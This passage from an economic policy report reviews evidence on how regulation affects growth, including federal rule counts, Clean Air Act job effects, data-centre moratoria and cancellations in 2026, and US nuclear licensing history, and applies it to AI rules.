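| Dawson and Seater, published version | All federal rules added since 1949 | 2 points lower |
| Coffey and colleagues | Federal rules added since 1980 | 0.8 points lower |
| Aghion and colleagues | French labour rules that start at 50 employees | 0.08 points lower, if growth tracks innovation |
| Andrews and colleagues | Rise in compliance work in US states, 2012 to 2023 | 0.05 points lower |
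| Goldschlag and Tabarrok | Federal rules in 75 industries, 1999 to 2013 | No link with startups or job creation |

The rows cover different rules and periods, so their estimates need not match. But the two very large estimates both come from counts of federal text, while the studies that compare similar firms or states find effects at least ten times smaller.

### What word counts leave out

A count of restrictive words gives the same weight to a "must" that requires a warning label and a "must" that bans a product. The White House count rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024. At that average pace, agencies would have added roughly 400,000 between 1980 and 2012. If those additions cost $5.4 trillion a year, each restrictive word costs about $13 million a year, and a regulation with 100 of them would cost $1.3 billion a year, whatever it required. Coffey and colleagues don't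 claim this, since they let the effect differ between industries. But the calculation shows why their average can't be used to estimate the cost of a single rule, including one on AI.

Dawson and Seater reply that there is no alternative to counting pages, because rules have no equivalent of a tax rate or a price. They add that economists accept equally crude totals for capital and schooling, and that measures that cover only a few kinds of rule can mislead. For example, an OECD index covering seven industries fell by 66% between 1978 and 1998, while the federal code as a whole grew by 47%.

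RegData also passes some basic checks. Goldschlag and Tabarrok report that waste management has more than ten times as many restrictions as courier services, and that restrictions on banks jumped after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation. Dawson and Seater's weaker assumption is that enforcement doesn't vary with the volume of rules. They looked for usable data on enforcement and found none.

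The Dodd-Frank jump also illustrates reverse causation, since Congress passed the law because banks had just collapsed. In a study comparing rules with bank growth over those years, the effects of the crisis could easily look like effects of the rules. The bias can also go the other way, if booming industries attract regulators and the boom hides the harm. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tried to reduce the problem by separating rules aimed at one industry from general rules, such as the minimum wage, which conditions in a single industry are unlikely to have caused. Neither type was associated with fewer startups.

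These studies also leave out most of the benefits that rules are meant to produce, because GDP doesn't count most prevented harm. Some benefits do count as output. Dawson and Seater give the example of limits on dumping waste in rivers, which raise the polluter's costs but lower those of firms downstream. A comparison using total US output would include both effects. Coffey and colleagues relate each industry's investment to the rules on that industry, so they could more easily miss gains in other industries.

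Some of the most quoted cost totals rest on much weaker evidence than any of these studies. The White House economists cite an estimate by Mark and Nicole Crain that rules cost $13,000 per employee in 2012. It comes from a 2014 report for the National Association of Manufacturers that put the annual cost of federal rules at $2.028 trillion. Parker (2019), in *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement*, traced $1.448 trillion of this to a comparison between income per head in 34 countries and a poll in which business executives rated their own country's regulatory burden.

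Richard Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, then applied the Crains' method to six other questions chosen at random from the same poll, and five gave significant results. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Hyping the Cost of Regulation*, reports that by this method organised crime costs the US $1.993 trillion a year and a lack of public trust in politicians costs $1.863 trillion. The White House economists also cite a $2.1 trillion estimate from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group. Parker found that $400 billion of an earlier edition of that estimate came, through a chain of citations, from a 1994 figure for telephone regulations that Congress dismantled in 1996. Two economists in that chain had tripled the 1994 figure.

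None of this discredits Coffey and colleagues, who used neither a poll nor a comparison between countries. The Mercatus Center presents their industry data as an improvement on both. Parker makes the broader argument that the total cost of regulation is unknowable and that good policy doesn't require knowing it.

A more modest defence of the large estimates is that rules do harm as they accumulate. Goldschlag and Tabarrok compare them to pebbles in a stream: no single pebble matters, but enough of them make a dam. Each rule could then pass its own cost-benefit test while the total did damage. If so, the remedy is to review old rules regularly and remove the useless ones. According to Andrews and colleagues, fewer than a third of OECD countries do this systematically. The accumulation argument is a weaker reason to reject the first few rules in a new field.

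### Limiting competition and limiting harm

The evidence is much more consistent for rules that keep firms out of a market or fix what they can charge. Until 1978, for example, a US federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes. A 2025 OECD working paper, *Regulation and Growth*, estimates that loosening such rules in energy, transport and communications between 1980 and 2023 raised labour productivity by about 5% on average across member countries, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. The gain was more than twice as large in manufacturing, which buys heavily from those sectors. Most of the harm to productivity came from barriers to entry. A follow-up, *Regulation and growth reloaded*, attributes a 1% gain to reform in retail and a 1.5% gain to reform in professional services.

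The evidence on prices is similar. *Do product market reforms work?* (Ennis and Thanacoody, 2025) collected studies of reforms from 1932 to 2011 and found that switching to rules that favour competition lowered prices by 19% on average. Rules that restrict competition for the sake of health, safety, the environment or financial stability had smaller effects on prices.

Rules meant to prevent harm have a mixed record, and their effects are smaller. Sinclair and Vesey, of the GW Regulatory Studies Center, report that the Congressional Budget Office found no statistical link between environmental rules and productivity across the US economy in 1985. Regulation can still hurt individual plants. Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite research in which more heavily regulated factories had lower productivity and slower productivity growth.

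*Regulation and Innovation*, a November 2025 review by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah for the British government's innovation agency, found that environmental rules have a moderate positive effect on green innovation, which fits the weak form of the Porter hypothesis. It also found that firms tend to respond to broad rules by inventing ways to comply, and to narrow rules by inventing ways around them. Strict liability laws may deter radical inventions, but moderate ones can help by making customers more confident in new products.

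The difference makes economic sense. When a government removes a barrier to entry, new firms arrive, prices fall and output rises, and the main losers are the protected firms. Nearly all of that gain shows up in GDP. When a government removes a limit on pollution, GDP includes the polluter's savings but misses most of the damage to everyone else. The OECD's economists therefore don't want less regulation across the board. Stefano Scarpetta, the organisation's chief economist, said in the OECD's *Improving the business environment and boosting skills and employment are key* (2026) that its advice was "not a call for deregulation for its own sake". Trade unions still object that the advice goes too far. In TUAC's *OECD Economic Outlook trade unions slam latest deregulation push* (2025), they blame slow growth on weak household spending and companies' focus on shareholders.

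### Where AI rules fit

AI rules aim to prevent harm. Colorado's repealed law was about discrimination, and California's SB 53 is about serious accidents. Neither fixes prices or reserves the market for existing firms, so the large and well-supported gains from deregulating airlines, telephones and electricity are a poor guide to what repealing AI rules would achieve.

But a rule that aims to limit harm can also limit competition. Requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model would be both a safety measure and a barrier to entry, as drug approval is. High fixed compliance costs can also keep small firms out. Limits on competition could matter more for AI than for most products. Energy and transport rules did widespread damage because every other industry buys from those sectors. If AI becomes as general an input as its developers expect, a rule that protected a few of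 them from competition would raise costs for all their customers. Andrews and colleagues also distinguish between limiting harm and limiting competition. They advise governments to keep AI markets open and to avoid fragmented or overlapping rules, but they don't advise leaving AI unregulated.

The French study is relevant to AI laws that exempt smaller companies. Exemptions spare startups, but they may also lead a growing firm to stay below the threshold. This risk depends on how much the firm's costs would rise at the threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million of revenue. If they cost about as much as the upper estimate for New York's similar law, $562,000, the increase is about 0.1% of revenue, and few companies would stay small to avoid it. An exemption from a duty to audit every product would be a much stronger reason to stop growing.

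Research on regulation gives little direct evidence about a technology as new as AI. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah found that most studies cover long-established industries and look at one type of rule at a time.

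## Whether investment and data centres move to places with fewer rules

Comparing regulated places with unregulated ones can make activity that has only moved look as if it has disappeared. How much activity moves depends on whether firms would save more than the move costs and whether the rule would still apply to them after they leave.

Site-based rules move planned projects more easily than finished ones. Suppose a company plans a data centre in a state that has just adopted a strict permit rule, and expects the rule to add $60 million in equipment and delay costs. An equally good site across the state line would cost $20 million more to connect to the grid, so the company builds there and saves $40 million. If it had already spent $100 million on foundations at the first site, it would stay and pay for the permit.

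Suppose a developer in San Francisco sells $1 billion of AI services a year to Californians, and California puts a safety duty on every model sold there. The duty costs the developer $500,000 a year, close to Rinehart's upper estimate for New York's RAISE Act. Moving its head office to Austin would save nothing, because it would still be selling to Californians. It could escape the duty only by giving up $1 billion of sales. A firm with $100,000 of sales in the state might well stop selling there, but its customers would then lose the product without any jobs moving to another state.

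A safety rule can also apply based on where a model is trained. If California regulated anyone who trained a large model within its borders, a developer could avoid the rule by training in Nevada.

### Factories under the Clean Air Act

The best evidence on whether rules move industry comes from air pollution law in the United States. The 1970 Clean Air Act led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common pollutants, and since 1978 the agency has judged each county separately. A large polluter that builds or expands in a county over the limit must install the cleanest technology in use, whatever it costs, and pay an existing polluter to cut emissions by at least as much as it will add. In a county under the limit, the regulator considers the cost to the plant. The same factory can face very different rules a few miles apart, and so can a data centre.

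In a 2002 study of manufacturing plants, the economist Michael Greenstone found that counties over the limit lost 592,000 jobs relative to the others between 1972 and 1987. That is about 3% of the 18 million manufacturing jobs the US had in 1970.

Opponents of regulation could easily read this as 592,000 jobs lost to the country, but a job that moves counts twice in such a comparison. If we treat the estimate as a simple gap between the two groups:

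*gap = jobs that disappeared + 2 × jobs that moved*

| Share of the displaced jobs that moved | Jobs that left regulated counties | Jobs lost to the country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 592,000 | 592,000 |
| Half | 395,000 | 197,000 |
| All | 296,000 | 0 |

We can't tell from Greenstone's comparison which row is right. "Moving" here would usually mean that a firm expanded a plant in a clean county when it might otherwise have expanded one in a dirty county, and seldom that it dismantled a factory.

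Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, found a problem with the early years of this evidence. Greenstone had used pollution monitors to work out which counties were over the limit before 1978, but the EPA had judged whole regions, so one dirty county put every other county in the same region and state on the list. In 1972 the agency listed 2,069 counties for airborne particles, two-thirds of the total. Using the official list, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs in polluting industries between 1969 and 1976, and no faster improvement in air quality. After 1978 the list for particles shrank to 433 counties and the rules for them became much stricter. By 1988 the listed counties had lost about 500,000 jobs relative to the others, and their air had become cleaner.

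Either change could explain the later job losses, because stricter rules give firms more reason to leave and a shorter list gives them more places to go. Cropper and colleagues point out that regulation can't steer growth towards compliant places when most places aren't compliant. If the same holds for AI, a strict siting rule in three states would move more investment than the same rule in thirty, though the wider rule would be more likely to stop projects altogether.

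Some of the cost was lost productivity rather than relocation. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million plant records from 1972 to 1993 to compare plants in different industries within a county, plants in the same industry across counties, and the same plants before and after their county's regulatory status changed. Polluting plants that stayed open in regulated counties produced 2.6% less from the same labour, capital and materials.

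They then corrected for two things that hid part of the damage. Regulated plants raised their prices, which propped up their revenue, and the plants that suffered most had probably closed and dropped out of the data. With both corrections, the loss was 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 prices, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits and roughly 0.3% of GDP at the time. This is a loss in the level of output, not its growth rate, and it leaves out the benefits of cleaner air. Ozone rules did the most harm, while carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise productivity, especially at refineries.

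These plants lost productivity because regulators usually told them which equipment to install, and scrubbers and compliance officers produce nothing to sell. A law that made AI developers use a large share of their computing power for tests could have a similar effect, but a duty to publish a safety plan takes very little of their labour or capital.

When a job moves elsewhere, the person who held it can lose income. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, followed individual workers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Workers at newly regulated plants lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly through time out of work and lower pay in their next job. Average earnings fell by more than 5% within three years and began to recover only after about five, according to IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016). Walker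 judged these one-time losses small compared with the law's benefits. Blocking a new data centre does less harm of this kind because the centre hasn't yet hired its staff.

### Pollution havens

The pollution-haven hypothesis is that globalisation concentrates polluting industry in poor countries with weak environmental rules (Copeland, 2013, *The Pollution Haven Hypothesis*). A weaker claim is that a country that tightens its rules will lose some dirty production to others. The weaker claim can be true while the hypothesis is false if wages, skills and access to customers matter more to firms than pollution rules do.

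The evidence mostly fits the weaker claim. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, found that strict rules can have a small effect on where firms put plants, at least in the short run and especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The other effects on competitiveness in their review were also small. The OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis* reports that a widening gap in strictness between trading partners doesn't change how much they trade overall, but gives the stricter country a slight disadvantage in dirty goods and a slight advantage in clean ones.

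AI investment may move more easily than these results suggest. A data centre that trains models can be far from the people who use them, whereas a steelworks needs ore, a port and nearby customers. Data centres also use a lot of energy, so they are more like the industries where Dechezleprêtre and Sato found effects than like the average firm. But a company that has bought land and waited years for a grid connection has a lot to lose by starting again elsewhere.

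### What decides where data centres go

Data centres need electricity, land and fibre-optic cable, and in 2026 electricity was the hardest to get. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to half of the world's projects due that year could face delays. Companies had announced as much as 11 gigawatts of capacity for 2026 that showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The causes included local opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment. The industry had still added a record amount of capacity in 2025.

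*CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), a trade-press account of the property company's figures for the first half of 2026, reports that local approval now matters alongside power and fibre. Capacity in the main US markets had reached 10.9 gigawatts, of which only 1.4% was vacant, or about 150 megawatts, enough for three 50-megawatt data centres. Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, the industry's traditional centre, in new construction. Builders may have gone to Georgia to avoid local opposition in Virginia, but Virginia's crowded grid would explain the shift just as well.

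When power is scarce, getting it sooner can matter more to a data centre's owner than light regulation. If a finished data centre would produce $400 million of value a year after running costs, getting power a year sooner is worth far more to the owner than avoiding a $60 million permit cost. A strictly regulated state with spare electricity could therefore attract a data centre that would otherwise go to a lenient state with a long wait for power.

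Tax breaks make it harder to tell whether light rules attract data centres. Many states have exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, which at a 6% rate saves $120 million on $2 billion of servers. When a state with light rules and a large exemption attracts data centres, the exemption may be the main reason. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026) lists the withdrawal of incentives among the year's main trends, alongside rules on energy and water costs and threats of construction bans. It reports that sixteen states had enacted 30 data-centre laws. Withdrawing an exemption may send a project to a neighbouring state, but if the exemption had only moved the project from one state to another, it cost taxpayers money without adding to national output.

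### Moratoria and cancelled projects

New York adopted the first statewide pause on permits for large data centres on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts some uses, including manufacturing, medical care and education. The pause lasts until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so developers can't know how long a delay to plan for.

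The pause affects a lot of proposed construction. In May, companies had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre power waiting with New York's grid operator, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Many of those projects would never have been built, since developers often apply in several places before choosing one.

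Some New York lawmakers wanted stricter limits on data centres than the state's moratorium. In June the legislature had passed a one-year pause on data centres of 20 megawatts or more (North Dakota Legislature, 2026). In early December a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

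Legislators in 15 states have proposed moratoria on data centres. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's passed both chambers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the industry's real worry about New York is "the precedent", since developers now have to assume that any state could do the same.

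The usual destinations are also becoming less welcoming, which supports Hoefer's point. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that Texas halted new grid connections for data centres until the state's grid operator completes an audit. By August more than 100 local governments across the country had banned or restricted data centres.

Several groups count the data centre projects that opposition has stopped, and they measure different things. The figures below come from the research groups Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch, as reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The last row is from McLaren's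 *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | What the count covers | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cancelled | 6 | Not given |
| 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
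| July to September 2026 | Halted | Not given | $64 billion |

Opposition to data centres has clearly grown since 2024, but not steadily. Data Center Watch called the first quarter of 2026 a structural shift rather than a spike, yet its count fell by 40% in the next quarter. That lower count was still nearly as high as the total for all of 2025.

The dollar totals are a poor measure of lost investment. They combine projects that were cancelled with projects that were only delayed, and nobody has tracked how many developers built the same project elsewhere. Some "blocked" projects also go ahead. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, Fortune reports. The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 equal about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035.

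Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that permitting reform would help growth in *The Economic Benefits of Permitting Reform*, published by the White House on 28 October 2026. The Supreme Court had already told lower courts in 2025 to police federal environmental reviews less aggressively, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The House later passed the SPEED Act, which would shorten and narrow those reviews, though several key senators doubted that it could pass the Senate without major changes.

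Faster federal permits are a better way to raise national growth than competition between states, because they apply everywhere, so any extra building they allow is less likely to come at another state's expense. But they help only projects that need federal approval, and a county can still stop a data centre on private land by refusing to rezone farmland.

### AI companies that threatened to leave

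Opponents of AI laws warn that developers, as well as data centres, will leave, but the best-known examples are threats rather than actual departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU AI Act, which was still in draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the Californian state senator Scott Wiener that Wiener's safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener answered that the bill would cover companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether people would have left. Its milder successor, SB 53, is a weak test because complying with it costs a large developer too little to justify moving.

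Threats like these are weak evidence, because a company that wants to stop a bill has reason to threaten to leave even if it would stay. Daniel O'Keefe's warning to Connecticut was a prediction about other people's companies. Actual moves leave records such as leases, payrolls and tax registrations, but they may have little to do with AI rules. In 2024, Elon Musk announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and he blamed a law about schools and gender identity. Musk's AI company, xAI, responded to Colorado's AI Act by suing. Suing makes sense for a company that sells nationwide, because winning in court could free it from the law and moving would not.

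Investors can also put their money elsewhere without any company moving. Between 2020 and 2025, American venture capital totalled €1.33 trillion, of which 34% went to AI, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). Europe's total was €252 billion, of which 18% went to AI. AI therefore received about €450 billion in America and €45 billion in Europe.

Most of this tenfold gap comes from the size of the two venture markets. If Europe had put the same 34% into AI, it would have invested about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. AI rules can't explain why Europe also has so little venture capital for every other industry. They could explain part of the difference between 18% and 34%, but so could America's head start in AI. Like Draghi, the Commission blames a shortage of large-scale capital. EU investors supply only 26% of the money in European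 AI deals above €25 million, and most late-stage funding comes from the US and Britain. The Commission proposed the AI Act, so it has an interest in this explanation, but its figures do show foreign investors putting money into Europe despite the Act. Studies of venture deals before and after the GDPR test the effect of rules more directly.

### When one state's loss is everyone's loss

New York's ban on fracking left gas in the ground that nobody could extract from Pennsylvania, but a company can build a data centre in either state. If one state's rules deter a company, the loss to the country depends on whether the company builds in another state instead.

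The data centre projects that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025 averaged about $3 billion each. Suppose a data centre of that size would produce $400 million of value a year after running costs, and the same money invested elsewhere in the economy would produce $250 million.

| What the company does after one state blocks the project | Cost to the country |
|---|---|
| Builds on an equally good site in another state | Nothing |
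| Builds where power costs $20 million a year more | $20 million a year |
| Builds a year late | $150 million, once |
| Never builds, and the money goes elsewhere | $150 million a year |

The country could even gain from a move. If the data centre would have raised its neighbours' electricity bills by $30 million a year, and a site with spare power costs the company $20 million a year more, the country is $10 million a year better off.

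Which case is most common depends on whether the industry is short of chips or of sites with power. If chips are scarcer, those meant for a blocked data centre go into another one, and the country loses little. If sites are scarcer, each blocked site reduces total capacity. The low vacancy rate and long waits for power suggest that sites were scarce in 2026, so the country probably lost more by blocking them than it would have a few years earlier.

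The cost also rises as more states act. A pause in one state sends developers to a neighbouring state, but a pause in most states would leave them few places to go. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide pause, and Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has endorsed the idea of a federal moratorium. Long and Webb quote another Democrat, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who says a blanket pause would hand AI to China. That objection is much stronger against a national pause than against New York's, since companies that can't build anywhere in the US can only build abroad or wait. Economists would also find the damage harder to measure, because a comparison between states would show no difference if they had all lost the same investment.

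## Energy: nuclear power and shale gas

Critics of AI regulation cite nuclear power more often than any other industry. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s, but placed no new orders for about thirty years after 1978. Cochrane blames the people who tried to steer the technology. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but utilities had several other reasons to stop buying them.

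### From boom to cancellation

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, both promoted and licensed nuclear power. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it, so it could spend money for years before learning whether the plant met the latest rules.

General Electric set off the boom in reactor orders in 1963 by offering to build a New Jersey plant for a fixed $66 million, even though it expected to lose money on the deal. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) own history. Manufacturers were soon selling 1,000-megawatt plants, though nobody had run one much larger than 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulators' caseload grew by about 600% and their staff by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from a year to more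 than 18 months.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction in Maryland, because the agency had barely tried to apply the new National Environmental Policy Act. The agency had to reconsider applications covering 97 reactors, according to Resources, though it let construction continue in most cases. Licensing slowed sharply and then recovered. In 1974 the AEC issued 13 operating licences in ten months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Meanwhile the agency was rewriting its rules on emergency cooling, after hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

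On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no rise in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator since 1975, paused operating licences until February 1980. It then imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants that were already running or half built.

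By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had already spent about $10 billion on the cancelled reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). That is roughly 0.3% of one year's GDP at the time.

### How a rule raises the cost of a plant

Suppose a regulator decides, halfway through construction of a nuclear plant, that backup electrical cables must run through separate rooms. Engineers redraw the plans, and crews tear out installed cables while other crews wait until the rooms are ready. The utility pays all of them, plus interest on everything it has spent so far.

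Idle time was a large part of nuclear cost overruns, though rules didn't cause all of it. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites interviews indicating that skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. The main causes were missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and crews whose schedules clashed.

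A hypothetical plant that would cost $5 billion if a utility could build it overnight can illustrate how much interest delay adds. The utility spends equal amounts at the start of each year of construction, and interest builds up until the plant opens.

| Schedule | Total cost at 8% interest | Total cost at 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in five years | $6.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Built slowly over eight years | $7.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
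| Built in five years, then idle for three | $8.0 billion | $11.8 billion |

Three extra years add between $0.8 billion and $4 billion. A delay at the end costs about twice as much as the same delay spread over construction, because by then the utility has borrowed all the money. Part of the 15% would only make up for inflation, so the real cost of delay in those years was lower than the figures in the last column.

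### How much of the cost came from rules

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs, which leave out interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much faster in the US than elsewhere, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive.

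Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues in its *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that American reactor costs rose in two steps, each after a regulatory upheaval. He reports that reactors finished under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build. For reactors under construction during Three Mile Island, the median cost was 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and the median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

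These before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of everything else that changed. The second is further biased because the reactors still unfinished in 1979 included projects that were already running late, and late projects tend to be expensive. One exception was the St. Lucie-2 reactor in Florida, which its owner finished in 1983 after six years, at $3,100 per kilowatt. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American costs eventually rose from about $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. St. Lucie-2 was under construction during the accident and faced the same regulator, so its owner's management probably mattered a great deal.

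Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticized the study's data and its measure of cost. They argued that overnight costs, which exclude interest, make no sense for projects that take a decade, since interest is much of the real cost. Counting interest would make the post-accident delays look even more costly, so this objection doesn't support the case that regulation was harmless. They also accepted that the accident raised costs through new requirements and longer construction. They disputed whether costs would have stayed low without it, noting that in the study's own figures, costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards.

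South Korea was the exception, with construction costs that fell steadily. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* credits a single utility that owns, designs and builds every plant and began by importing proven foreign reactors. Koomey and colleagues answer that the cost figures come from that utility and that no independent auditor has checked them. Some of the savings may also have come from weak checks. In 2012 and 2013 South Korea shut several reactors after finding parts with forged quality certificates.

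France also built with one state-owned utility and a few standard designs. AEI reports that its reactors took 65 to 90 months to build, while American construction times grew from 40–60 months to 150–200. French costs still rose with each new series. Koomey and colleagues say costs rose faster than the 2016 study shows, because the official French accounts it relied on left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. They put the programme's full cost, with interest, at €106 billion, against the study's €73 billion. Both countries regulated reactors too, so their experience doesn't show what the US would have gained from weaker safety rules. It does suggest that a stable design and one experienced builder can keep costs down under regulation.

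Eash-Gates and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of safety rules from other causes of rising costs. Across 107 American plants, they found that costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its total nuclear capacity. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was cheaper than any built later. For one standard design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

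For the containment building, they traced costs from 1976 to 2017 and assigned the increase to causes:

- About 30% came from safety inspections and procedures that interfered with work on site.
- About 30% came from research and development, chiefly a new design with a much thicker steel shell.
- Most of the rest came from declining performance on site, for reasons such as poor morale and late materials.

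The 30% for safety procedures probably understates regulation's full effect. The new design was partly meant to make reactors safer, and constant rule changes could have lowered morale. Nordhaus argues that the largest regulatory costs are in the designs themselves, such as the double containment and four separate backup cooling systems in France's newest reactors. The analysis also covered only containment costs, which were 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost, so the split may not hold for the rest of the plant. The research supports the claim that regulation was a major cause of rising costs, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share.

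### Why the orders stopped

Even if regulation caused most of the cost increase, it might not have caused the cancellations. The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons utilities gave for abandoning the 100 reactors, often more than one per reactor.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
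| Changing rules, licensing delays and uncertainty | 37, never for this reason alone |
| Another source of power became cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by around 3%. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. From 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more, according to Koomey in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Interest rates peaked at around 20%. Some utilities had started building plants with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

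Slow demand can't be the whole explanation, because it affected coal plants too. Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units over the same period, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. They probably cancelled more nuclear capacity because of its cost and long construction times, and regulation contributed to both. The reasons utilities themselves gave for the cancellations are also imperfect evidence. They could charge customers for an abandoned plant only if they had spent the money prudently, so they had good reason to blame events outside their control.

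Orders for new American reactors stopped in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. This timing weakens the argument of some defenders of regulation that the accident ended the orders, whatever the NRC did next, although a poll did then find for the first time that more Americans opposed new reactors than supported them. It equally weakens the argument of critics who blame the rules that followed the accident. The NRC also licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

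The accident and the rules that followed it probably had more effect on later events. In 1989 GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that high costs and strong public opposition were keeping utilities from ordering nuclear plants.

### What the lost reactors cost

Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and $14 trillion in health costs. These figures are far too large to blame on regulation, because the paper starts from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. That many 1,000-megawatt reactors, running 90% of the time, would have produced about twice as much electricity as the United States generated that year.

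A more modest calculation starts with the 100 cancelled reactors. Running 80% of the time, they would have produced about 770 terawatt-hours a year. Assuming each terawatt-hour of coal power causes ten deaths through air pollution, replacing coal with these reactors would have saved about 7,700 lives a year, or some 230,000 over thirty years. The true number is probably lower, because this assumes utilities would have finished every reactor and closed coal plants to make room for them. The lives saved would still far outweigh the harm done by Three Mile Island.

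The effect on economic output was smaller, because coal plants supplied the electricity instead. But the Energy Information Administration thought that finishing many of the cancelled reactors would have saved the country money, mainly by replacing oil and gas. Rules that block a technology reduce output less when another can do the same job, though the substitute can be more dangerous.

### Licensing reform since 2025

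In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing, and the NRC's first major change to the reactor rules under that order became final only on 22 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies can now support an application with test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military, but they must still meet the NRC's safety requirements.

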